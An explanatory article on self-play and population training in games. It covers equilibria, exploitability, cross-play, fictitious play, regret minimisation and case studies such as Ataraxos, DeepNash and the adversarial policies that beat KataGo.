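# Self-play and population training as stand-ins for optimal or human behaviour

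## What would it mean for a self-play policy to stand in for optimal or human play?

Self-play is a method of training artificial agents for games and other tasks with several participants. The agent plays against, or alongside, current or past copies of itself, so nobody has to recruit human players. In related methods, it plays with a population of other artificial agents. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, list Go, Quake, Dota and StarCraft among the games in which agents with this kind of training have done impressively against human experts.

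Training produces a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every situation the agent can observe. People then use the policy in ways that were never tested in training. Some treat it as optimal play, and others use it in place of a human opponent or partner in an experiment or product. Whether either use is sound depends heavily on the kind of game.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

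In matching pennies, two players each show Heads or Tails. The row player wins a point if the coins match, and the column player wins it if they differ. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Column shows Heads | Column shows Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Row shows Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A best response is the policy that earns most against given policies of the other players. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on what game theory shares with reinforcement learning (machine learning in which agents learn from reward), illustrates this with a two-player game. Each player shows Heads or Tails, and the row player wins 1 from the column player if they match and loses 1 if they differ. If the column player shows Heads 70% of the time, the row player should show Heads every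 time, winning 70 rounds in 100 and losing 30, for an average of 0.4 a round. A column player who notices will switch to Tails, the row player will follow, and the two will keep switching unless both show Heads exactly half the time. That pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone, and each player averages 0.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Collaborative games are the opposite extreme, in which all players receive the same payoff. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. Most situations in life are mixed-motive, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1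 each if both defect, but a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would do better if both cooperated.

"Optimal" therefore means different things in different games. Garrido-Merchán finds the term unambiguous only when all players share one reward, and even then reaching the optimum depends on every player doing their part. In two-player zero-sum games, the usual substitute is the policy with the best worst-case outcome, which the minimax theorem links to equilibrium. Mixed-motive games have no agreed substitute.

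### The training loops

Self-play starts from a policy that is random or close to it. Copies of the policy play every role in the game, a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to higher payoffs more likely, and the updated copies play again. In the simplest version, the opponent is always the latest copy. Other versions store old copies and draw opponents from them. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes a scheme that adds the current policy to the store after every episode, with the aim of training a learner to reliably beat randomly chosen older versions of itself. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of StarCraft II agents, explains that once an opponent has been drawn, the learner can treat it as part of the environment, which allows the use of ordinary single-agent algorithms. Strictly, this is valid only while the opponent's policy stays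 fixed, but in self-play the opponent is learning too.

Population-based training is a different idea, and it originally had nothing to do with opponents. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a more efficient way to tune hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that govern how a network learns. The procedure trained many models in parallel with different settings and periodically compared their scores. It replaced a lagging model's weights and settings with those of a better one, changed the settings slightly at random, and continued training. This worked for machine translation, which involves no other player.

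In games, the members of the population also become each other's opponents or partners. Carroll and colleagues used a population of three. They trained every pairing together, then replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best, giving each of the copy's settings a 33% chance of being multiplied by 0.75 or 1.25. All the members learn at once, and the copying makes them more alike.

Training against a partner population works in two stages. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and saved each one before any learning, at half its final score, and at the end of training. The different starting points were meant to produce different habits, and the early saves supplied less skilled partners. They then froze the whole collection and trained one new agent as a best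 response to it. Agents that learn together can adapt to each other, but because these partners were frozen, the new agent had to do all the adapting.

The literature uses "population based training" both for the copy-and-replace loop of 2017 and for methods that train agents against a population of policies. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, uses the term for training against a population of different policies. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) applies it to a method that grows a population by repeatedly adding a response to a mixture of its existing members. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) uses it for a two-stage procedure that builds a diverse population and then trains one agent with it. The distinction matters because poor results with human partners for the 2017 loop are little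 evidence about agents that learned from a frozen, deliberately varied population.

### Exploitability and cross-play

An agent's score during training depends on both the agent and the players it trains with, so the score can be high even when the policy does poorly against anyone else. Researchers use two other measures, one for competition and one for collaboration.

Exploitability is how much a policy loses against its worst-case opponent, relative to the value of a zero-sum game. The value is what a player gets on average when both sides play an equilibrium, and in matching pennies it is 0. A player who shows Heads 70% of the time loses an average of 0.4 a round to an opponent who always makes the choice that beats Heads, so the policy's exploitability is 0.4. For toy card games such as Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, a program can enumerate every situation and compute exploitability exactly.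 In larger games, a common fallback is to freeze the policy and train a new agent solely to beat it, as *NashPG* (2025), which presents a method for finding equilibria, does. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so if the new agent fails, the policy may be sound or the agent may have been too weak.

Even an exact exploitability figure doesn't show how well a policy plays against most opponents. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis, gives the example of a strong chess program that can be beaten by one clever line of play. Its exploitability is the same as that of a program that resigns every game.

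Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to see whether they work with partners they never met. When they fail, the usual reason is a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if all players follow it. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives the example of driving on the right. It arranges the results in a matrix, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the score when policy *i* plays with policy *j*. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other entries show how well policies play with strangers. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020), two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Agents trained by self-play scored a perfect 1.0 with themselves but failed entirely with agents from other runs,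 because each run had settled arbitrarily on one of the nine.

In cross-play, an agent's partners may come from the same training method with a different random seed or from other methods, and *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) reports the two cases separately. Coordinating with partners from the same method is presumably easier. Both cases test zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner at the first meeting without prior agreement or practice, but neither involves a person. Testing with people is expensive, so researchers increasingly replace them with a human proxy, a model trained on human play, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes. Researchers usually make the proxy by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of a policy that copies recorded actions.

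### Three claims that come apart

Saying that a policy can stand in for a player may mean that it is near-optimal against anyone, that it does well with or against people, or that it predicts what people do. If people played perfectly, and there were only one perfect way to play, the three meanings would be nearly equivalent, which is probably why people so often conflate them. But they differ even in matching pennies. Suppose the human is the 70%-Heads player, and three different policies each play the row seat.

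| Row player's policy | Average payoff against this human | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Heads every time | 0.4 | 1 |
| Heads 70% of the time | 0.16 | 0.4 |

No opponent can beat the even mixture on average, but it wins nothing from a human who plays heads 70% of the time, and it mispredicts how often that human plays heads by 20 percentage points. Always playing heads wins the most possible from this human, but would lose every round to an opponent who noticed the pattern. The 70% policy predicts the human perfectly, so another agent could train against it in place of the human without missing anything. As a player, though, it wins less than half as much from the human as always playing heads does.

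Larger games behave the same way. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, studied zero-sum games with many equilibria and found that which one a policy played made no difference against a best-responding opponent. It changed results only against fixed opponents who were not playing an equilibrium. Most people fit that description, so a proof that a policy is optimal doesn't show how well it does against a human.

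A policy that does well against people may still be far from optimal. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against the Go program KataGo running at superhuman settings. The adversaries won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts could learn the method and use it unaided.

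Predicting what people will do is also different from playing well with them. The agent that Strouse and colleagues trained with frozen partners used no human data and had no incentive to act like a person, yet it scored higher with human partners than an agent trained with a cloned human model. Conversely, in experiments with the cooking game Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues found that a cloned model predicted people reasonably well but was a weaker partner, at least for a simulated human, than an agent trained to respond to the clone. A cloned model reproduces people's mistakes, which a good partner would compensate for.

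Equilibrium play can be a bad forecast of how people play, even when they all reason sensibly. In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. But a player who expects the others to choose at random should name 33.33, and a player who expects the others to reason that way should name 22.22. If three players name 0, 22.22 and 33.33, the one who named 22.22 wins.

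### What happens when the human errs

Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why agents trained without humans can cope with human players in one kind of game but not in another. In both trees, the agent goes left or right, then the human goes left or right. The agent plans its move assuming the human will choose optimally.

In the competitive tree, the human wants to minimize the agent's score. For each of its own moves, the agent takes the lower of the two scores the human could leave it with, and it picks the move where that score is highest. This is the move to the right, which scores 3 if the human correctly replies by going left. The human goes right by mistake, so the agent gets 7.

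The players share one score in the collaborative tree, so the agent looks up the *higher* of the two scores after each move. It goes left, expecting a reply that earns 8. The human mistakenly goes left too, and the team gets 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

If *u(a, h)* is the score after the agent's move *a* and the human's reply *h*, the competitive agent expects max over *a* of min over *h* of *u(a, h)*, and the collaborative agent expects max over *a* of max over *h* of *u(a, h)*. A human who departs from the plan can only raise the competitive agent's score or lower the collaborative agent's. The collaborative agent's 8 is therefore a ceiling, and the competitive agent's 3 is a floor, provided that the competitive agent really has found the move with the best worst case (KataGo evidently had not). The 3 is not the most the agent could get from this particular human, just as the even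 mixture does not get the most out of the 70%-Heads player.

The ceiling is more misleading the more often the human departs from the plan. If the human departs from it with probability *p*, going left in the collaborative tree is worth 8 − 7*p* on average. Self-play effectively trains the agent at *p* near zero, since its partner is a copy that has learned the same plan. A human who slips one time in ten lowers the average only to 7.3, which is tolerable. But if the human goes left every time, perhaps out of a habit that works well among people, *p* is 1 and the team scores 1 in every game.

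## What does self-play guarantee in two-player zero-sum games?

The theory of self-play is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where some training procedures are guaranteed to approach a policy that no opponent can beat on average. The proofs apply only to particular learning rules, and many concern the average of all the policies played during training, which can differ greatly from the last one. The simplest form of self-play, in which an agent learns to beat its latest copy, has no such guarantee and can cycle through the same policies forever.

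### The minimax theorem

Let *x* be the row player's policy, *y* the column player's, and *u(x, y)* the row player's average payoff, so that the column player gets −*u(x, y)*. Suppose one player has to announce a policy before the other chooses, revealing the probabilities but not which action will come up. This looks like a handicap, but in 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, by which a player who announces well loses nothing:

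max over *x* of min over *y* of *u(x, y)* = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u(x, y)*

The row player announces first on the left-hand side, and the column player on the right. Both sides equal the value of the game, *v*. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who had to announce a single action could be beaten every round, but one who announces that they will play each action with probability 1/3 averages 0 against any reply, so *v* is 0.

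Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, derives the theorem from linear programming, and the same derivation gives a fast way to compute an equilibrium from the payoff table. But the table has a row for every complete plan of play, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game tree. For a game like poker, the table would be too large to write down, which is one reason to learn by playing instead.

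Let *x\** be a policy that achieves the maximum on the left. It earns the row player at least *v*, whatever the column player does. A policy *y\** that achieves the minimum on the right holds the row player to at most *v*. If the players use *x\** and *y\**, the payoff is exactly *v* and neither player can gain by switching, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden also proves the converse, that every equilibrium in these games is a pair of such policies.

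Equilibrium policies are therefore interchangeable. If (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) are both equilibria, then *x*₁ secures at least *v* and *y*₂ concedes at most *v*, so (*x*₁, *y*₂) is an equilibrium with the same payoff. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives a small game with many equilibria. The entries are the row player's payoffs.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
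|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The value is 1/4, and the row player secures it by playing Top with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. One self-play run might finish at 0.3 and another at 0.7, and both would be optimal whichever run the column player came from. In the narrow corridor, by contrast, both people stepping left is an equilibrium and so is both stepping right, but they collide if each follows a different one.

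MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, state that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in a two-player constant-sum game, the resulting policy guarantees an average payoff of at least the game's value against any later opponent. If the rules favour one seat, the other seat's value is negative, so an equilibrium player may lose on average from that seat. But the player averages at least zero over equal numbers of games in each seat.

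### Regret and average policies

Regret links learning to equilibrium. It is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same opponent moves. Suppose that over ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, your opponent played rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, and you broke even. Playing paper every time would have won five rounds and lost two, so your total regret is 3, or 0.3 per round.

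Let *x*ₜ and *y*ₜ be the policies in round *t*, and let *x̄* and *ȳ* be their averages over *T* rounds. The two players' total regrets are:

*R*₁ = max over *x* of Σ *u(x, y*ₜ*)* − Σ *u(x*ₜ*, y*ₜ*)*

*R*₂ = Σ *u(x*ₜ*, y*ₜ*)* − min over *y* of Σ *u(x*ₜ*, y)*

When we add them, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel, because one player's winnings are the other's losses. Also, using *x* once against each of *y*₁ to *y*ₜ earns the same total, on average, as using it *T* times against *ȳ*. Dividing by *T* therefore gives:

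(*R*₁ + *R*₂)/*T* = max over *x* of *u(x, ȳ)* − min over *y* of *u(x̄, y)*

The first term on the right is the most that any policy can win against *ȳ*, which is at least *v*. The second is the least that *x̄* can win against any opponent, which is at most *v*. Their difference, the duality gap, is the sum of the exploitabilities of *x̄* and *ȳ*. So neither average policy is exploitable by more than (*R*₁ + *R*₂)/*T*, and neither player could gain more than that by switching to another policy.

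The last requirement is a learning rule that keeps regret low against any opponent. One such rule, exponential weights, gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far. With *n* actions, its regret per round shrinks in proportion to √(log *n* / *T*). If two copies of the rule play each other, each player's regret per round goes to zero and the average policies approach equilibrium, although the individual policies *x*ₜ and *y*ₜ may not converge.

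### Rock-paper-scissors, round by round

Suppose self-play in rock-paper-scissors starts with a copy that always plays rock, and each new copy is a best response to the one before. The second copy plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each copy beats its predecessor every time, so training would look successful if measured by those wins. Yet every copy has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, however long training continues. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) trace the failure to a hidden assumption that an agent that beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones. This is roughly true in games where each player has something like a strength rating and the higher-rated player tends to win.

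Averaging the copies gives the equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors only because the game is so symmetrical. The cycle contains each action equally often, which happens to match the equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses a variant in which any round with paper in it pays double. The best responses run through the same cycle, so the copies still average one third each of rock, paper and scissors, but the equilibrium is now 40% rock, 20% paper and 40% scissors. An opponent who always plays scissors wins an average of 1/3 per round against the even mixture.

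Fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, fixes this by having each player best-respond to all of the opponent's past actions instead of only the latest one. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the exact sequence of actions for ordinary rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors.

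After the first round the record is all rock, so both players switch to paper and play it for three rounds. The record then holds one rock and three papers. Against that record, scissors would score 2 in total (three wins and a loss) and paper only 1, so they play scissors for the next five rounds. They then play rock for seven rounds and paper for nine, and keep cycling in this order, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After 9*k*² rounds, each player has used rock 3*k*² − 2*k* times, paper 3*k*² times and scissors 3*k*² + 2*k* times.

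| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 0.222 |
| 900 | 31.1% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 33.1% | 33.3% | 33.6% | 0.002 |

The average strategy approaches one third for each action, but the latest action remains just as exploitable. Stopping after 90,000 rounds and keeping only the current best response would produce a player that always makes the same move.

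Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average policies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. She needed a separate argument because fictitious play does not keep regret low against every opponent. An opponent who knows the rule can predict each move and beat it. Moon proved that in some games with a range of equilibrium mixtures, the row player's average can never settle on any one of them, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee because equilibrium policies are interchangeable.

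Slow convergence is a bigger problem. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability under fictitious play falls as *t* to the power −1/2, where *t* is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Wang disproved this with a ten-action game in which exploitability falls only as *t* to the power −1/3, without relying on awkward tie-breaking. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then proved that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they built a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions in which exploitability falls as *t* to the power −1/*k*. With 76 actions (*k* = 8), halving exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. Exponential weights would need only about four times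 as many in any of these games, so convergence in the limit is a poor reason to choose a method.

### How larger systems deal with the cycling

Training against randomly drawn past copies applies the idea of fictitious play to whole policies instead of single actions. If each new policy were an exact best response to an even mixture of all the earlier ones, the method would be fictitious play. The guarantee would then cover a player who draws a policy from the pool at random before each game, but not the newest policy, which is just the latest best response. A pool that keeps only recent copies is weaker still, because it may no longer contain the strategies that would beat an agent returning to its old habits. Pools do help in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues compared methods on games in which players divide limited resources between several contests, where cycles are common. Training against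 an even mixture of past agents greatly outperformed training against the latest copy.

**Counterfactual regret minimisation.** *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed how to apply the averaging result to games with hidden information without writing out the enormous payoff table. The method breaks regret down by information set, a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart, such as all the hands an opponent might hold given the same visible cards and bets. For each action in each information set, the algorithm records how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there, weighting each round by how likely chance and the opponent were to allow that situation to arise. The next policy picks actions in proportion to their positive regret.

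In rock-paper-scissors, a player who loses to rock with scissors would have earned 1 more with rock and 2 more with paper. These differences are the player's regrets, and the next policy plays each move in proportion to its regret, so it is one third rock and two thirds paper. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the sum of the positive regrets over all information sets is at least as large as the player's overall regret. Reducing the regret at each information set separately is therefore enough to reduce overall regret, and the average policy approaches equilibrium.

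They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, grouping similar hands together to reduce the game from nearly 10¹⁸ states to about 1.65 × 10¹². After two billion iterations, which took under 14 days on four processors, the average policy had an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 for a player who always folds. The 2.2 figure applies only within the simplified game. An opponent who distinguishes hands that the program groups together might win much more, and they had no practical way to compute how much.

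*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced **policy-space response oracles**, an algorithm that keeps a population of policies and a table of how they score against each other. In each round, it computes a mixture over the population, uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against that mixture, adds the policy to the population, and simulates games to fill in the table. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the cycling version of self-play, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give an older algorithm called double oracle.

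Double oracle solves rock-paper-scissors quickly. If the population starts with rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors next. The equilibrium of all three is to play each one third of the time. No strategy beats that mixture, so the algorithm stops. Lanctot and colleagues point out that rock-paper-scissors is a worst case, because the population had to include every strategy in the game. Double oracle would be impractical in a large game whose equilibrium mixes over a vast number of policies, although they cite evidence that many games need far fewer.

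**Regularised methods.** Methods that depend on averages are awkward for neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour. Researchers have to store all the old networks or train another one to imitate the mixture. They have therefore looked for last-iterate convergence, in which the latest policy itself approaches equilibrium. Ordinary gradient learning lacks this property, and in rock-paper-scissors it circles the even mixture or spirals away from it. A penalty for straying from a fixed reference policy, usually one that plays every action equally often, can make it spiral inward.

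Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, call their version magnetic mirror descent. Each update maximises expected payoff, minus α times the distance from the reference policy, minus a second penalty for moving too far in one step. They proved that the latest policy converges exponentially fast to the equilibrium of the game with the α penalty included, rather than that of the original game. In the variant where paper counts double, with α at 1, the policy plays paper about 27% of the time instead of 20% and loses 0.23 a round to a best-responding opponent. With α at 0.1, it loses only 0.02.

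Two common methods remove the remaining error. The first gradually reduces α during training, which *EMAgnet* (2026) credits as part of the method behind a superhuman program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. The second, regularised Nash dynamics, periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. Holeček and Lisý explain that this solves a series of penalised games whose solutions approach an equilibrium of the original game. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the penalties need careful tuning and proposes a method without them. Still, penalties work well with ordinary learning algorithms. *EMAgnet* describes an earlier comparison on five large hidden-information games, in which a standard policy-gradient method with a strong penalty matched or beat deep-learning versions of the three older approaches (fictitious play, double oracle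 and counterfactual regret minimisation).

### What the guarantee leaves out

An equilibrium policy does not adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, which is why the even mixture won nothing from the 70%-Heads player in matching pennies. It still benefits from some mistakes, such as always folding in poker, but it gains nothing when an opponent plays the right actions in the wrong proportions. Lanctot and colleagues also worry that policies trained only against equilibrium mixtures may generalise badly to parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches, since a weak opponent can easily lead the game there. They therefore forced some weight onto every policy in the population, which widened the experience gained in training but made the approximation of the equilibrium less precise.

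The theorem also doesn't describe how people play, and in games with several equilibria it doesn't single out one policy as a prediction. In Moon's example, a row player who chooses Top 30% of the time and one who chooses it 70% of the time both play optimally. Lanctot and colleagues contrast their method with behavioural game theory, in which researchers deliberately limit how well the modelled players reason in order to predict human choices.

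The guarantee also requires two players and zero-sum payoffs, because the derivation above relied on one player's winnings cancelling the other's losses. Without this cancellation, low regret generally leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on a shared history that a newcomer lacks.

Even in two-player zero-sum games, the proofs assume an idealised learner. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) notes that all the classical work on fictitious play assumes known payoffs. A deep-learning agent has to estimate them from a limited number of games, and it may never try the one line of play that would expose a weakness. Its best responses are approximate, and its network may be unable to represent the equilibrium. Theorists can sometimes partly extend a guarantee to such agents. Holeček and Lisý, whose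 agents practise inside a learned simulation of the game, proved that their guarantee holds if the simulation is ideal, but found that their training method can fail to learn an accurate one when the game involves chance. Plaat's textbook on reinforcement learning in games, *Learning to Play* (2020), described a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning as future work.

It is therefore easy to overstate how close a trained agent is to optimal play. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, where both players see the whole position. Go is such a game, but KataGo, which learned it largely by self-play, lost to the adversaries described earlier.

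## How close to optimal are the agents that self-play has produced in competitive games?

Self-play has produced agents that beat the best human players in many two-player zero-sum games. But people may be far from optimal themselves, and a short match gives even a champion little chance to find a rare weakness. Exploitability measures the distance from optimal play directly, but researchers have seldom tested it in large games. When they tested it in Go, a program far stronger than any professional lost most of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

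### Wins against people

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone and beat the strongest programs of the time. In 2019, its AlphaStar learned StarCraft II first from recordings of human games and then by playing in a league of agents, some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. It reached the top rank on the game's public ladder. DeepMind judged both programs by their wins and ratings.

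Naive self-play can produce an agent that beats top human players even in a game with hidden information, where it was thought to fail. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that this supposed failure led researchers to develop numerous alternatives over the past decade. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with plain self-play, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent finished first in all ten weekly standings of a public ladder and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

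Those scores are 74% and 64% of the games. Losing some games to the humans doesn't indicate a flaw, since luck matters when players can't see everything, and even a perfect player would lose some. But the scores don't rule out a flaw either, because an opponent who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit might win far more often than either champion did.

### Putting a number on exploitability

As described earlier, an opponent trained solely to beat a frozen copy of the agent gives a lower bound on exploitability. The bound is the opponent's average score. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the players swap sides equally often, so that the value of the game is 0. In a game without draws, an opponent who wins a fraction *w* of the time averages

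*w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1.

If an opponent wins 75% of its games against the frozen agent, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.5, where 1 is the worst possible. A win rate of 40% doesn't show whether the agent is exploitable.

A positive bound may show only that the agent is imperfect, since anyone could train a Go program for another year and beat the old version with the new one. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a cycle, in which the new opponent beats the frozen agent, the frozen agent beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the new opponent. A cycle shows that the new opponent has found a specific weakness in the agent and isn't simply the better player.

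AlphaZero's method did poorly on this kind of test. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a replica of AlphaZero for Go. The opponent won 90% of games when the replica chose moves directly from its neural network. It won 65% when the replica also searched ahead, using 800 visits per move (a visit is one step in which the search examines a position). By the formula above, the replica's exploitability with 800 visits is at least 0.3. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with this much search, the replica plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

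### Ataraxos and Stratego

Stratego is much harder to search than poker because so much of it is hidden. Each player arranges 40 pieces whose types stay hidden until they fight. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human Stratego players.

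Ataraxos learned by self-play without human games. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learn from the results of the same games. As in the regularised methods described earlier, training penalises the agent for straying from a random reference policy. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink together, which keeps the learning from cycling. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the penalty too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but its play lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit.

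A third network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, using the self-play games as examples. During a match, Ataraxos uses this network to search ahead before each move. With 20 legal moves, for example, it would:

1. Sample about 50 plausible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. Try each of the 20 moves in each arrangement, for 1,000 simulated continuations in all, and play each continuation out to a depth of 40 moves with its own move network on both sides.
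3. Average the predicted results for each move, and shift probability towards the better moves, with penalties for straying too far from the move network or the random reference policy.
4. Draw its move at random from the resulting probabilities.

This search uses a copy of Ataraxos as a stand-in for the human. It guesses the hidden pieces as if the opponent had arranged and moved them as Ataraxos would, and it simulates continuations in which the opponent keeps playing that way. Relying too heavily on this assumption makes the program weaker. On a rating scale measured against a fixed opponent, the search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218 when it was penalized for straying from the move network, but lowered it to 1733 without the penalty. Sokota and colleagues explain that the unpenalized search exploited quirks of its own move network that other opponents don't share.

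The main training run took 163 million games and a week on 16 H100 processors. Together with the network for guessing hidden pieces, it cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices.

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, then played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. The match was a better test of weaknesses than most. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, so he could have repeated any simple trick that worked. He also had time to prepare between games and earned an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Visitors to the 2025 world championship also played Ataraxos and won 2 of 40 games.

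Niemeijer played more games of Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side. He first lost 26–21, with 3 draws, to a version of the program that did not search. He then played 50 games against the full program and lost by more, 31–14 with 5 draws, although it arranged its pieces in the same way and he already knew something about how it played.

None of these results gives a useful bound on how exploitable Ataraxos is. Niemeijer lost the main match, averaging −0.7 a game, but that doesn't show how much an opponent trained to exploit the program could win. Sokota and colleagues report no test in which they trained such an opponent against the frozen program. Ataraxos is clearly better than people at Stratego, but its distance from optimal play is unknown.

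DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, shows how much results against people depend on who those people are and what they know. DeepMind designed it to approximate a Nash equilibrium through self-play, and *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as playing at a human-expert level. It won 42 of 50 games on a website in April 2022. But according to Sokota and colleagues, most strong players had left the site by then, and the opponents didn't know that they were facing a program or that its strategy was fixed. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, including Niemeijer. It had trained on about 5.5 billion games, more than 30 times as many as Ataraxos.

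### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo is much stronger than the best human Go players. In July 2026 the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat it 2–1, but Shin had a two-stone handicap, meaning two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, so the result doesn't show that they are equally strong. Three games are also too few to measure how large a handicap a top professional needs.

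Wang and colleagues beat KataGo without any handicap by training an adversary on games against a frozen copy of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves because its purpose was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network, whereas in ordinary self-play it would have used its own. Wang and colleagues therefore had to be able to run a copy of KataGo, but they did not need to see its weights.

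A newly initialised network loses almost every game to a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the player with more territory wins. The adversary secured one small corner and left a few stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. A human would treat those stones as dead and award the area to KataGo, but under the computer rules used in KataGo's training, the stones kept the area from counting. KataGo passed anyway, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13%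 as much computing power as KataGo's.

That trick is easy to block, so Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which exploits a deeper weakness. It lets KataGo's stones form a closed ring around a small group of its own stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to protect the ring, and the adversary captures all of it at once. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It also won 72% of games against the unpatched program with 10 million visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay any human.

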